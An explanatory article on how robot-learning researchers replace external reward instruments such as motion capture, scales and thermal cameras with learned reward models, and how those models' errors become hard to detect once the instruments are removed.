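# Learned reward models in place of reward sensors in robot learning, and how they fail when the sensors are gone

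## How is reward measured on a real robot, and what does sensor loss remove?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a numerical score for how well it is doing its task. For many tasks, researchers get that score from equipment outside the robot, such as cameras that track its position or a scale under the cup it is filling. A reward model is a function, fitted to logged data, that predicts the score from the robot's own sensors. It lets researchers remove the outside equipment and have the robot work, and perhaps keep learning, in places that lack it. However, they then have no measured score to compare with the model's predictions.

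### A robot that learns to walk

This kind of trial-and-error learning is called reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) used it to teach Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk across a flat floor without a simulator or prior model of the robot. Fifty times a second, Minitaur's onboard computer collects an observation consisting of the eight motor angles, the roll and pitch of the body, and how fast the roll and pitch are changing. The team left out yaw, the direction the body points, because that reading drifts quickly. The computer then issues an action, which consists of a swing angle and an extension for each leg. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Here it is a neural network that also receives the last five observations and actions, because the hardware responds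 with a delay.

Each step goes into a log as a transition: the observation, the action, the next observation and, where someone has measured it, a reward. The reward is the number that scores the step. For Minitaur it was

$$r_t = w_1(x_t - x_{t-1}) - w_2|\ddot{a}_t| - w_3|\phi_t| - w_4\sum_{i \in \{1,2\}}\max(\bar{q} - q_i,\, 0)$$

with weights of 1.0, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. The first term is the distance the robot moved forward during the step. The other terms are penalties: for jerky joint motion, computed from the last three actions, for a body that rolls to one side (φ), and for front legs (with joint angles q₁ and q₂) that fold under the robot beyond a set threshold.

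The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, and learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. In a plain sum, the intermediate positions in the first term cancel, leaving the distance between start and finish, so Minitaur's return is roughly the metres it walked minus its penalties. Haarnoja and colleagues' algorithm also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, to keep the robot trying different actions. After about 400 attempts of at most ten seconds each, about two hours in all, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second.

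The measured reward enters the algorithm at a single point. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after action a in situation s, and improves it by shrinking the squared gap

$$\big(Q(s_t, a_t) - (r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}))\big)^2$$

where V is the estimated value of the next situation and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q. Any number in the slot marked r will drive this process, whether or not it describes what happened on the floor.

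Minitaur can compute three of the four reward terms from its own motors and inertial sensor, but it can't measure x, its position in the room. The team measured x with motion capture, which uses tracking equipment placed around the workspace. A separate program matched the position data to the robot's log by timestamp, calculated the reward and stored it for training. At the final walking speed, x changes by only about six millimetres per step, but the task depends on measuring that change. Without the first term, which uses x, only penalties remain, and a Minitaur that stands upright and never moves gets the best possible total, zero.

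### Why a simulator needs no instrument

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object, so a programmer can compute a reward, such as distance walked, directly from those values. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) describes a simulated digging robot whose reward can depend on the motions of millions of separate grains of lunar soil. The paper notes that on the Moon, even the volume of soil dug out would be hard to estimate reliably.

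A physical robot has only its observations, which are partial and usually noisy and delayed. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review their own experience with grasping, manipulation and walking. They report that the travel of a legged robot's body is hard to measure precisely with onboard sensors, and they call scoring a real task a perceptual problem of its own. Robots with cameras have this problem too. If the policy works from images, the reward must also come from images, which may require a hand-built vision system, and that partly defeats the point of learning from images. The alternative is to install sensors in the room to measure the reward.

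A reward sensor is external equipment that researchers use to compute the reward. The true reward is the score that the task's designer wants maximised, which a working reward sensor would measure with some error. The robot's onboard sensors are the cameras, joint encoders and other sensors that stay on it after deployment.

### The instruments and what they cost

Ibarz and colleagues list the ways they obtained rewards on real robots. The first is adding sensors. They used motion capture to measure walking speed, and an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, to measure the angles of a door and its handle.

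For the door experiment in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016), Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues fixed the inertial unit to the door handle, guided the arm by hand through a successful opening, and recorded the readings that an open door produces. They scored later attempts by how closely the readings matched, with small penalties for fast or forceful motion. The trained policy worked from a camera looking over the arm's shoulder and never received the unit's output. It opened the door in 93.3% of 30 random placements. The unit is cheap and precise, but it registers nothing until the handle moves, so the team had to add enough random motion for the arm to touch the handle in at least a tenth of its attempts. Each unit also scores only one door, so a robot practising on the doors of an office building would need a unit on every handle.

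For pouring, the natural instrument is a scale under the receiving vessel, which measures mass and so gives the volume if the liquid is known. In *Guided Policy Search with Delayed Sensor Measurements*, Schenck and Fox (2016) put a bowl on a laboratory scale with a resolution of a tenth of a gram and ran 500 pouring trials of 25 seconds each. An experimenter filled the cup with a precise amount of water before each trial. The robot's final pour was within 10 grams of the target for all the starting amounts they tried. The scale's built-in filter delayed its readings by half a second to a second, which is long enough to matter when water is already in the air, so Schenck and Fox had to feed several past readings into the policy to compensate.

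A scale measures how much liquid there is but not where it is. A thermal camera can locate the liquid if it is heated first. *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (Schenck and Fox, 2016) used this method to label the pixels that contained water.

In the Minitaur experiments of *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), the robot kept getting tangled in its cables as it walked and turned, so the researchers built a rig to hang the power, communication and motion-capture lines above it. This setup is workable over a few metres of laboratory floor but not on a building site, and another planet has no motion-capture system to connect to.

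Not every task needs such equipment. Ibarz and colleagues also describe a grasping robot that judged success by checking how far its gripper had closed and comparing images with and without the grasp. In other work, they gave the robot an image of the desired outcome, and it used a learned video predictor to plan towards it. These methods work when the onboard sensors can clearly detect success or a single image can show it, but Ibarz and colleagues say that none of them necessarily extends to every task one might want.

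Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most successful robot-learning experiments had instrumented the environment in some way, whether to compute rewards, reset the scene between attempts or obtain the true state. They described instrumenting every environment as manual and tedious. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, made the related point that the work must be redone for each new task, because a thermal camera set up to track a fluid is little help in scoring a folded cloth. Reward sensors therefore stay in the laboratory mostly because of this labour, which grows with the number of places and tasks, and much less because of the price of the device.

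### Three jobs of a measured reward

While the reward sensor works, its readings serve three purposes, and a paper that reports a successful replacement has often tested only the first.

Reward measurements are used to train the policy, where they supply the r in the formula for Q. A reward model's prediction, written r̂, can replace the measured r without changing the rest of the algorithm. Whether the resulting behaviour is any good depends on how accurate r̂ is in the situations the robot encounters.

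Reward sensors also correct the reward model. As the policy changes during training, the robot reaches situations that are missing from the log, where the model may be wrong. Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained on example images to estimate the probability that the task was done. The robot found an unusual arm position for which the classifier gave a probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. Singh and his colleagues fixed this by continuing to train the classifier as the robot learned, using images from the robot's latest behaviour as counterexamples. In a later version, they also asked a person to label between 25 and 75 images as success or failure. A reward sensor provides such labels at every step without human help. The reward model cannot provide them for itself, because if its own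 prediction r̂ is the only available target, the measured error is zero however wrong the prediction is.

Reward sensors also show whether the robot still works. Ibarz and colleagues found that one of their best grasping policies lost 5% of its performance within as few as 800 grasps on a single robot because the fingers had degraded. Noticing a 5% loss requires a steady record of real outcomes. In extreme cases, they report, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks as the robot's mechanics changed.

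Could an operator watch the predicted reward instead? Write the prediction as the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r + e. Averaged over a day's work, a change in the prediction is then

$$\Delta \bar{\hat{r}} = \Delta \bar{r} + \Delta \bar{e}$$

With a reward sensor, the operator can compare the predicted reward r̂ with the measured reward r and calculate the model's error. Without one, the operator knows only r̂ and can't tell a change in r from a change in the error. A fall in predicted reward may mean that the robot's fingers are worn or that the model has become inaccurate. A steady prediction may mean that neither has changed or that the two changes cancel out. A sudden fall is still a reason to check the robot, but the prediction can't independently confirm that the robot is doing its job.

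In *FlowVLA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a scale to train and evaluate a pouring robot, but not to control it. The robot pours a requested weight of liquid and decides for itself when to stop. It learns its movements from human demonstrations, without a reward, but it uses the scale in much the same way as a reward-learning robot would. Readings from the scale, which sat under the receiving container, served as training labels for a model that estimates the poured mass from cameras, joint positions and a force sensor in the wrist. The deployed controller had no access to the scale. In tests with water and targets of 100, 200 and 300 grams, the robot missed by 13.1 grams on average, and 53.7% of all attempts completed the task and landed within 10% of the target. The researchers could calculate these figures because they left the scale in place for the evaluation. In a kitchen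 without the scale, the robot could still estimate the mass, but nobody could measure its error.

Sensor loss means that the reward sensor has stopped reporting and no new true rewards arrive. It ends all three uses, and a reward model restores the first. If a person still labels an outcome now and then, those labels restore a little of the other two, and the loss is only partial.

### Losing the reward sensor is different from losing the model's inputs

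A reward model's inputs can also fail. If the motion-capture system in Minitaur's laboratory is switched off while the motor encoders and inertial sensor keep working, a model trained on those onboard readings still predicts reward as well as before, at least for the kind of walking in its log. If an encoder slips while motion capture is running, the predictions go wrong, but engineers can detect the error by comparing them with the measured reward, then repair the encoder or retrain the model. An input fault is worse once motion capture is off, because engineers no longer have a measured reward to check the predictions against.

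Camera data can degrade for mundane reasons. When Ibarz and colleagues checked their data, they found that the ceiling lights had been switching off automatically for part of the night, so the robots' images were very dark even though no camera was broken. A reward model would still have output a number for each of those images.

The two kinds of loss can also have a single cause, because one instrument may supply both the reward and the observation. In *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019), motion capture measured the speed of a Minitaur's body. The reward penalised any departure from the desired speed, and the same speed reading was part of the state from which the robot planned its steps. Schenck and Fox's pouring robot depended even more on its instrument, a scale. Its state consisted of the wrist angle, the amount still to pour, the change in that amount since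 the last step, and the water left in the cup. Only the wrist angle came from the robot, and the other three depended on the scale. Without the scale, that policy cannot run, even with a perfect reward model.

An engineer who plans to remove an instrument therefore has to trace everything that uses its readings. Chebotar and colleagues used the inertial unit only to score their door policy, so the trained policy can open the door without it. Similarly, in Orsula and colleagues' simulated study of adaptation without reward, the damage affects wheels, thrusters or a tool, while the reward predictor still receives its inputs.

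## How is a reward model trained from logged transitions?

While the reward sensor still works, a robot's log can pair every onboard observation with a measured reward. Fitting a reward model to this log is ordinary supervised learning. An optimiser adjusts a function, usually a neural network, until its output for each observation is close to the measured reward. Mistakes tend to occur before the fitting, when people assemble the log. Even a well-fitted model can't reliably predict rewards that depend on things the onboard sensors don't register.

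### From the log to a working model

The log must contain failures for the model to learn when to give a low reward. The *Reward Model Guide* for RLinf, a software framework for robot reinforcement learning, tells users to save every episode (one complete attempt at the task), whether or not it succeeded. For a task in which a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, must reach a fixed position, the guide recommends approaching the target slowly to collect varied failures, then making small movements around it to collect varied successes.

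Engineers then align the onboard observations with the instrument readings in time. Schenck and Fox's scale had a delay of up to a second. With a delay like that, a robot that records ten images a second would store each image next to a weight from up to ten images earlier. A model fitted to those pairs learns to predict an old weight, and testing it on other episodes from the same log doesn't expose the mistake, because the test labels are late by the same amount. Once engineers know the delay, a program can correct the log by pairing each image with the reading already stored one delay later.

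A program computes the reward for each step from the aligned readings. The reward formula determines what the model needs as input. Minitaur's reward used two successive positions and the last three actions, so a model that received only the current observation couldn't reproduce it. For tasks that either succeed or fail, someone has to decide which frames count as success. *WoVR+* (2026) trains policies for a two-armed robot inside a learned simulator (a world model) and takes its rewards from an image classifier. The classifier is trained with frames from the first annotated success onward as positive examples, and with earlier frames and all frames of failed attempts as negative examples.

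If successes are rare, a classifier can be right most of the time by always predicting failure. *WoVR+* therefore samples each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, and RLinf's default for hand-labelled data keeps two failure frames for every success frame.

Engineers test the model by comparing its predictions with measured rewards on episodes kept out of training. They should hold out whole episodes, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In RLinf's hand-labelling procedure, an operator steers the arm through a single long episode and presses a key to mark frames until there are 50 successes and 150 failures. The software then sets aside a fifth of the frames for validation. A validation frame can be nearly identical to a training frame from a fraction of a second earlier, so a high validation score is weak evidence that the model will work on the next episode. RLinf partly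 makes up for this with a live mode that shows the model's success probability at every step while the operator drives the arm by hand. For a different reward model, which works from short image sequences, RLinf does split the data by episode.

The trained model can label stored data that has no rewards, or score new experience as the robot gathers it. In RLinf's simulated workflow, the policy's reward is a weighted sum of the environment's own reward and the model's output. In RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, which uses a physical arm, the model's output replaces the environment's reward entirely and also triggers the reset for the next attempt. Errors do more harm here, because a false success both rewards the policy and ends the attempt. *WoVR+* has a similar weakness. Once its classifier detects a success, the reward stays on for the rest of the attempt, even if only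 one frame was wrongly classified as a success.

### Estimating the quantity or predicting the reward

The network can estimate the quantity that the instrument measured, such as the mass in a cup, instead of predicting the reward directly. A written formula then turns the estimate into a reward. Yang and colleagues' pouring model estimates grams, though they use the estimate for control and not for reward. An estimate in physical units is easy to check against a scale, and a designer who wants 200 grams instead of 100 can change the formula without changing the network. The formula can also use exact values where the robot has them, so on Minitaur the network would only have to supply the forward movement.

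But the formula can magnify the network's errors. Suppose a camera on a robot like Minitaur located it with a typical error of 5 millimetres at each step, independent of the errors at other steps. The reward uses the difference between two successive positions, which would have a typical error of about 7 millimetres (5 × √2). The robot moves only about 6 millimetres per step, so single rewards would be mostly noise. When the rewards are summed, however, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total for a ten-second walk of 3.2 metres would still be off by only about 7 millimetres. A network that predicted each step's forward distance directly could be far more accurate per step but less accurate over the whole walk. If it overestimated each of the 500 steps by 1 millimetre, its total would be half a metre too high.

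If a model predicts the reward directly, nobody needs to name or measure an intermediate quantity. The labels can come from a person's judgement, or from a formula with many terms that would otherwise each need an estimator. However, the network learns the formula as a whole, so changing the weight on jerky motion, for example, means recomputing every label and refitting the model.

*Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) falls between these two approaches. The researchers taught a robot to open the kind of door that Chebotar and colleagues had fitted with an inertial unit. They replaced the unit's reading in the reward formula with a network's output and removed the reading from the robot's state. They trained the network on videos of demonstrations, without logged readings. With this reward, the real robot learned about as fast as it did with the instrumented reward,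 or faster, even when the videos showed people or different doors.

### What each loss makes the output mean

A loss is the number that the optimiser shrinks during fitting, and it determines how to read the model's output. For a reward measured on a numerical scale, the usual choice is the squared error

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i - \hat{r}(o_i)\big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the measured reward of the $i$-th logged step and $\hat{r}(o_i)$ is the prediction from its onboard observation. The output is an expected reward in the same units as the label, so a programmer can add it to other reward terms or sum it over an episode.

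When the label y is either 1 for success or 0 for failure, the standard loss is the cross-entropy, which Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, write for a reward model as

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\,y\log p(o) - (1-y)\log\big(1-p(o)\big)$$

Confident wrong predictions produce a large loss. For a success, predicting p = 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for p = 0.5. The output p estimates how often the task was done in training frames that look like this one. It doesn't measure progress, so a model of this type should give a value near 0 when a robot is halfway through a job.

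A ranking loss needs even less from the labels, only which of two frames had the higher reward. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, use the logistic form

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \log\!\left(1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{-y\,(s_0 - s_1)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the model's scores for the two frames, y is 1 if the first frame had the higher reward and −1 if the second did, and τ sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference between the scores. Training skips pairs with equal rewards. The same loss works whether the ordering comes from a measured reward, a person's preference or the order of frames in a successful demonstration.

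In the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that scores learned from preferences are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those compared in training. A model can order every state correctly and still change which behaviour the robot prefers. Suppose three states have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. Two steps in the middle state are worth 0.8, less than the total of 1 for one step in each of the other two. A ranking model could score the states 0, 0.6 and 1, which keeps the order but makes two steps in the middle state worth 1.2, so the robot would prefer them. The zero point is also arbitrary. If episodes end at success, adding a positive constant to every score rewards the robot for taking longer.

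### A peg that looks seated

Take all the logged steps that share the same onboard observation o, and suppose the model outputs a value v for them. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - v)^2 \mid o\big] = \big(v - \mathbb{E}[r \mid o]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(r \mid o)$$

The variance doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v equals E[r | o], the average reward given the observation. This is useful when the instrument is noisy, because errors that average to zero cancel out in a well-fitted model, although the model still learns any constant offset in the instrument. But averaging also removes every difference in reward that the onboard sensors don't detect.

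Consider a robot that pushes a peg into a hole. A fully seated peg has a reward of 1 and a peg that stops a millimetre short has a reward of 0, but the two look the same in the robot's camera. In 80% of the logged images with this appearance, the peg is seated. The model must give one number for all of them, and squared error makes that number 0.8. It is 0.2 too low for the seated pegs and 0.8 too high for the others, so the average squared error is

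$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16$$

Using a larger network or a longer log of the same images doesn't change the 0.16. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the mean prediction and the mean reward over these images are both 0.8.

Changing the loss doesn't help. Cross-entropy also leads to 0.8. Under a ranking loss, identical images get identical scores, so a pair of identical images, one of a seated peg and one of an unseated peg, always has a loss of log 2, the same as for a 50/50 guess.

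The robot's reward then depends on choices unrelated to the peg, such as the classifier's threshold. *PAKT* (2026), which covers peg insertion and three other assembly tasks, gives a reward of 1 when its image classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, a classifier that output 0.8 for the ambiguous image would give no reward for any of these pegs, seated or not. With the threshold of 0.5 in RLinf's simulation example, it would give a reward for all of them.

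Rebalancing the classes also changes the output. If successes make up a tenth of the whole log and training samples both classes equally, each success counts nine times as much relative to a failure as it would without rebalancing. The odds of success for the ambiguous image rise from 4:1 to 36:1, and the fitted output rises from 0.8 to 0.97, well above *PAKT*'s threshold.

Estimating the depth first and then applying a formula causes a different error. These pegs are on average 0.2 millimetres short of seated. If the formula accepts anything within half a millimetre, applying it to the average depth gives every peg a reward of 1. To get 0.8, the model would have to estimate the probability of each depth and average the rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

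An expected reward of 0.8 is correct for a policy that leaves pegs short exactly as often as in the log. But the 80% depends on the logged behaviour, and a policy trained on the prediction receives the same reward for stopping a millimetre short as for seating the peg.

The remedy is an input that separates the two cases. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*, a 2022 paper on robots that learn to drive from stored data, states that learned labels work as long as the image fully contains the reward signal. For the peg, a reading of the arm's height or of the force at the wrist might be enough, if it can resolve a millimetre. A short history of images can help when the current frame is ambiguous but earlier ones weren't. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that visually similar states can mean different things depending on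 what came before, and that longer histories are harder to use while the robot is still working. Without such an input, it would at least help if the model could flag that it lacks the evidence, but none of the 27 reward evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested, many of them large video-language models, had an output for that.

### Reward sketching and the relabelled log

A learned reward model can score observations recorded before it was trained, including those a robot logged while doing something else. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) built a system on this idea at DeepMind, described in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. Instead of relying on a reward sensor, they had people move through the video of an episode and draw a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task had advanced. The top band was reserved for frames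 in which the robot had achieved the goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute. The method suits tasks where people can reliably compare two moments, and Cabi and colleagues considered it a poor fit for walking, which is repetitive, or for tasks where speed matters.

The annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better but were often inconsistent about the overall scale, so the team trained the model on the order of frames within each episode. If one frame's sketched value exceeded another's by more than 0.2, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher, and the loss grew in proportion to any shortfall. A second loss term, with ten times the weight, required frames sketched above 0.85 to score at least 0.9 and frames sketched below 0.85 to score at most 0.7. This term tied the scores to a fixed standard of success, which ranking alone would not do.

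Annotators sketched 894 episodes for the task of lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one. The researchers trained the reward model on about nine in ten of these episodes and used the rest for validation. The model then labelled all the block-handling data, 37,900 episodes or 193 hours, for the new task. Much of this data came from other tasks, and 71 hours came from a script that moved the gripper to random places. The policy learned only from this relabelled log, without moving the robot. When a trained policy behaved in ways that the model scored too highly, annotators sketched those episodes and the team refitted the model, usually two or three times per task.

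An operator then judged success on the real arm from ten fixed starting positions in each condition. The hard condition used less familiar objects in more awkward places, and the unseen condition used green objects absent from training.

| Data used to train the policy | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| All relabelled data | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
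| Without the random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only episodes of the same task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |

Each cell covers ten starting positions, so a difference of ten points is a single trial. The drop in the last row is far larger than that, and since the team used the same reward model in every row, the missing data must have caused it. In a separate experiment, people kept sketching while the robot practised inserting a USB key. The policy started from 100 sketched demonstrations and passed 80% success within eight hours, with about 65 further sketches added during practice.

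Konyushkova and colleagues tested how few labels a reward model needs, using a simulated arm and four tasks with about 8,000 logged episodes each. In one version, they labelled only 181 to 371 episodes, depending on the task, as ending in success. They did not label the frame at which success occurred. For training, they set the reward in those episodes to 0 up to a chosen time and 1 afterwards, and to 0 in every frame of the remaining episodes, although some of those had succeeded too. To correct the wrong labels, they split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, used each classifier to relabel the other half, and repeated this.

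In several cases, policies trained on the resulting rewards performed nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true rewards. Policies that imitated the successful episodes, without using rewards, scored only a third to two thirds as high as those trained on true rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that a reward model doesn't have to be perfect to produce a useful policy. Their learning algorithm probably helped, because it copies logged actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated value, and so tends to keep the policy near situations where the reward model had data.

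Offline reinforcement learning can also use unlabelled transitions without a reward model. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled transition a reward of zero and found that this often worked well. The labels are wrong wherever the robot did something useful, but the extra transitions still teach the algorithm what actions lead to, and that can outweigh the bias. Cabi and colleagues did not include zero rewards in their comparison, so their results show the value of a large and varied log with predicted rewards, but not how much of the gain came from the predictions.

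### Predicted rewards against analytic ones

A reward model is easiest to compare directly with the true reward in a simulator, where the reward is known exactly. Krack and colleagues call this exact reward the analytic reward. They trained one model on 24 simulated tasks, most of them from Meta-World+, a benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons or pushes objects on a table. The model receives two camera images and a written description of the goal. DINOv3, an existing image network, and a small language model turn these into numbers. Training uses the ranking loss and adjusts only a small network that takes those numbers as input.

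Much of the work went into the data, because expert policies produce trajectories that are all alike and naive random actions leave the arm hovering in one place. The researchers repeated each random action several times so that the arm travelled further. They also had the expert policies switch to random actions after solving a task and switch back once the task was undone. After they removed near-duplicates, 770 trajectories and about 169,000 steps remained.

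On new trajectories from the same tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. Surprisingly, accuracy fell for larger differences. Krack and colleagues trace this to the moments just after success, when the expert starts acting randomly. An object slipping from the gripper looks much like one held in it, but the reward is drastically different, as in the peg problem. The accuracy figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance because they use the best camera arrangement and wording for each task. The model ordered pairs much less accurately along random trajectories than along expert ones, which matters because a policy that learns from scratch begins with random behaviour.

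The model was trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one. Its pairwise accuracy was 0.93 for opening and 0.51 for closing, which is close to chance. Part of the drop comes from the test, because the analytic reward for closing is nearly always zero on random trajectories while the model's scores vary. The model's ordering was better on expert trajectories, where the rank correlation was 0.72 for closing and 0.94 for opening.

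For the policy experiment, the researchers chose eight of the training tasks and a standard learning algorithm, PPO. They didn't swap the analytic reward for the predicted one. They kept the simulator's true success signal and added a shaping term from the model,

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where φ is the model's score and s and s′ are the states before and after a step. Over a whole episode the discounted terms cancel, much as Minitaur's positions do, and leave only the first score and a discounted last one. A robot therefore can't build up reward by lingering in a state that the model scores too highly. In theory, such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. Krack and colleagues caution that the theorem assumes a score based on the full state, whereas theirs comes from images that may miss part of it.

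With up to a million training steps, PPO solved some tasks, such as closing a window, from the success signal alone. It solved most of the others only with the analytic reward or the model's predicted shaping, and it failed the assembly task with all three signals. The model's scores could therefore guide learning on tasks where the success signal alone was too sparse.

That result is narrower than replacing a reward sensor, because the simulator still reported every true success and gave the policy the exact positions of the objects. A robot that had lost its sensors would have neither, and the model can't supply the success signal because Krack and colleagues didn't train it to detect success. Other software mixes predicted and true rewards in the same way. One of RLinf's example configurations gives a reward of 1 for a favourable judgement from a video-language model and 20 for a true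 success reported by the simulator.

Krack and colleagues also trained the model on a simulated copy of a physical arm's setup, then ran it on expert recordings of the real arm picking up a cube. The predicted reward had a plausible shape over the task. They could only check the curves by eye, because the real setup had no instrument to measure the true reward.

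## How well has learned vision replaced thermal cameras and motion capture?

Neural networks using ordinary camera images have replaced thermal cameras and motion capture for some laboratory measurements. In the main studies of pouring and of turning objects in a robot hand, researchers used the networks' estimates to guide the robot's movements, not as a reward. The errors they found in these estimates also matter for reward models, because a reward formula needs the same volumes and positions.

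### Hot water as a source of labels

Water is hard to pick out in a colour image, and it doesn't show up on a depth camera. In their 2016 vision study, Schenck and Fox heated the water to about 93°C so that it stood out in thermal images. They mounted the thermal camera just above the colour camera of Baxter, a two-armed research robot. To match the pixels of the two images, they shone a spotlight on a printed checkerboard. Its black and white squares warmed by different amounts, so the pattern appeared in both images, and they used its corners to map one image onto the other. This mapping holds at only one distance from the cameras, but the robot always poured at that distance. They then used a temperature threshold to label each pixel as water or not water.

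Schenck and Fox converted pixels to volume using a 3D model of each receiving container. For every possible volume, a program calculated how high the water would stand and which pixels would show it, then compared that prediction with the thermal labels. A hidden Markov model, which tracks a changing quantity through a series of noisy readings, combined the results over time. To produce training labels, it processed the whole recording at once, so later frames could correct early errors, such as those caused by a splash up the side of a mug. They also weighed the water in the three containers, a bowl and two mugs, and found that their method overestimated the volume in each. They fitted a linear correction for each container, so the final labels depended on a scale as well as a thermal camera.

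The robot made 279 pours of 25 seconds each, aiming for 250 ml from a cup that started with 300, 350 or 400 ml. A random 75% of the pours went into training and the rest into testing. The first network estimated how likely each pixel in a colour image was to show water. The second estimated the volume from a series of these probability maps, cropped around the container. A hidden Markov model then smoothed the volume estimates, in steps of about 20 ml.

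Schenck and Fox compared the second network with the 3D-model method on the test recordings, now running that method without hindsight or the scale correction. The method had fairly small errors with either the thermal labels or the first network's labels, but the second network came closer to the corrected volumes and needed no thermal camera or container model. Surprisingly, the second network did best with only the water maps, without the colour or depth images that show a container's shape. The comparison somewhat favours this network, because it had learned from labels that included the scale correction.

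Schenck and Fox then ran 30 new pours, ten per container, in which the robot relied on its colour camera. The targets ranged from 100 to 300 ml. A hand-written controller tilted the cup to 75 degrees, adjusted the wrist speed according to the difference between the target and the estimated volume, and turned the cup upright once the estimate reached the target. Measured on a scale, the pours missed the target by 38 ml on average, and almost all were within 50 ml.

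Schenck and Fox's earlier robot, which used feedback from a scale, had poured to within 10 grams, or about 10 ml. That isn't a controlled comparison, because the earlier policy was trained on a single target of 100 grams and was given the amount of water in the cup. Both papers describe their robot as roughly as accurate as a person, but Schenck and Fox put human error at about 10 grams in the scale study and expected a person to be off by about 50 ml in the vision study.

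### Turning the volume estimate into a reward

The robot in the vision study didn't learn from its volume estimates. They fed a controller whose settings Schenck and Fox had chosen by hand. To use them for reinforcement learning, a designer would add a formula such as

$$\hat{r} = -\,|g - \hat{V}|$$

where g is the target volume and V̂ is the estimated volume at the end of the pour. The best possible reward is zero. If the policy also needs to know how much is left to pour, as the one in the scale study did, the network has to supply that too.

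Scoring a pour is in one way easier than controlling it, because a program can compute the reward after the water is still, while a controller needs a volume estimate immediately. The program could then run the hidden Markov model over the whole recording, as Schenck and Fox did for their training labels.

However, it matters a great deal whether the errors are consistent or random. Suppose the network always overestimates by 30 ml and the target is 200 ml. The predicted reward is highest when the robot pours 170 ml, so the robot will learn to pour that much. If the errors are random and equally likely in either direction, learning is slower but 200 ml remains the best amount to pour. An average miss of 38 ml doesn't distinguish these cases, because it ignores the direction of each miss.

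A designer should also avoid using the same estimate to stop the pour and to score it. Schenck and Fox's controller stopped pouring when V̂ reached g, so the formula would give a nearly perfect reward at that moment, whatever a scale would show. Waiting for the last drops to fall would reveal any extra water that left the cup late, but not an error in the estimate itself.

Schenck and Fox also point out that tests on recordings can't show how a wrong estimate affects the rest of a pour. In a live pour, a wrong estimate changes the speed of the wrist and so the flow of water, which can lead to images that the network handles even worse, so they ran the 30 live pours instead of relying on the test recordings. A reward model can cause the same problem more slowly, as wrong rewards change the policy over many attempts.

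### New containers and cheaper labels

Schenck and Fox also state that their training set was small, so they expected the water detector to work only in the setting of the study. They measured this problem in a follow-up, *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks* (2017), by training detectors on 1,009 robot pours and testing them on 20 pours into four unfamiliar containers. Their score combines how many water pixels the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and 100% is perfect.

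| Input to the detector | Score on training pours | Score on unfamiliar containers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 95.1% | 23.7% |
| Greyscale images and motion between frames | 81.5% | 49.4% |

The new containers explain only part of the drop, since any network tends to do better on the videos it was trained on. But an engineer who looked only at the first column would choose colour images, which did worse on new containers. Removing colour and adding motion probably helped because the network could no longer rely as much on the look of particular objects. The same change helped in simulation, where the researchers left one container out of training. The colour network's score fell from 63.6% on the training data to 40.1% on the new container, while the score of the network that used motion instead of colour fell only from 57.6% to 52.2%.

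The simulated task included liquid hidden inside containers. The real-robot task had no labels for training or testing on hidden liquid, because a thermal camera labels only the liquid in view. *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation* (Schenck and Fox, 2017) instead runs a simulation of the water alongside the real pour, and uses the water pixels in the camera image to correct the positions of the simulated particles. The corrected simulation can estimate how much water is in an opaque container. However, it needs a 3D model of every object and a detector that already works, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar settings.

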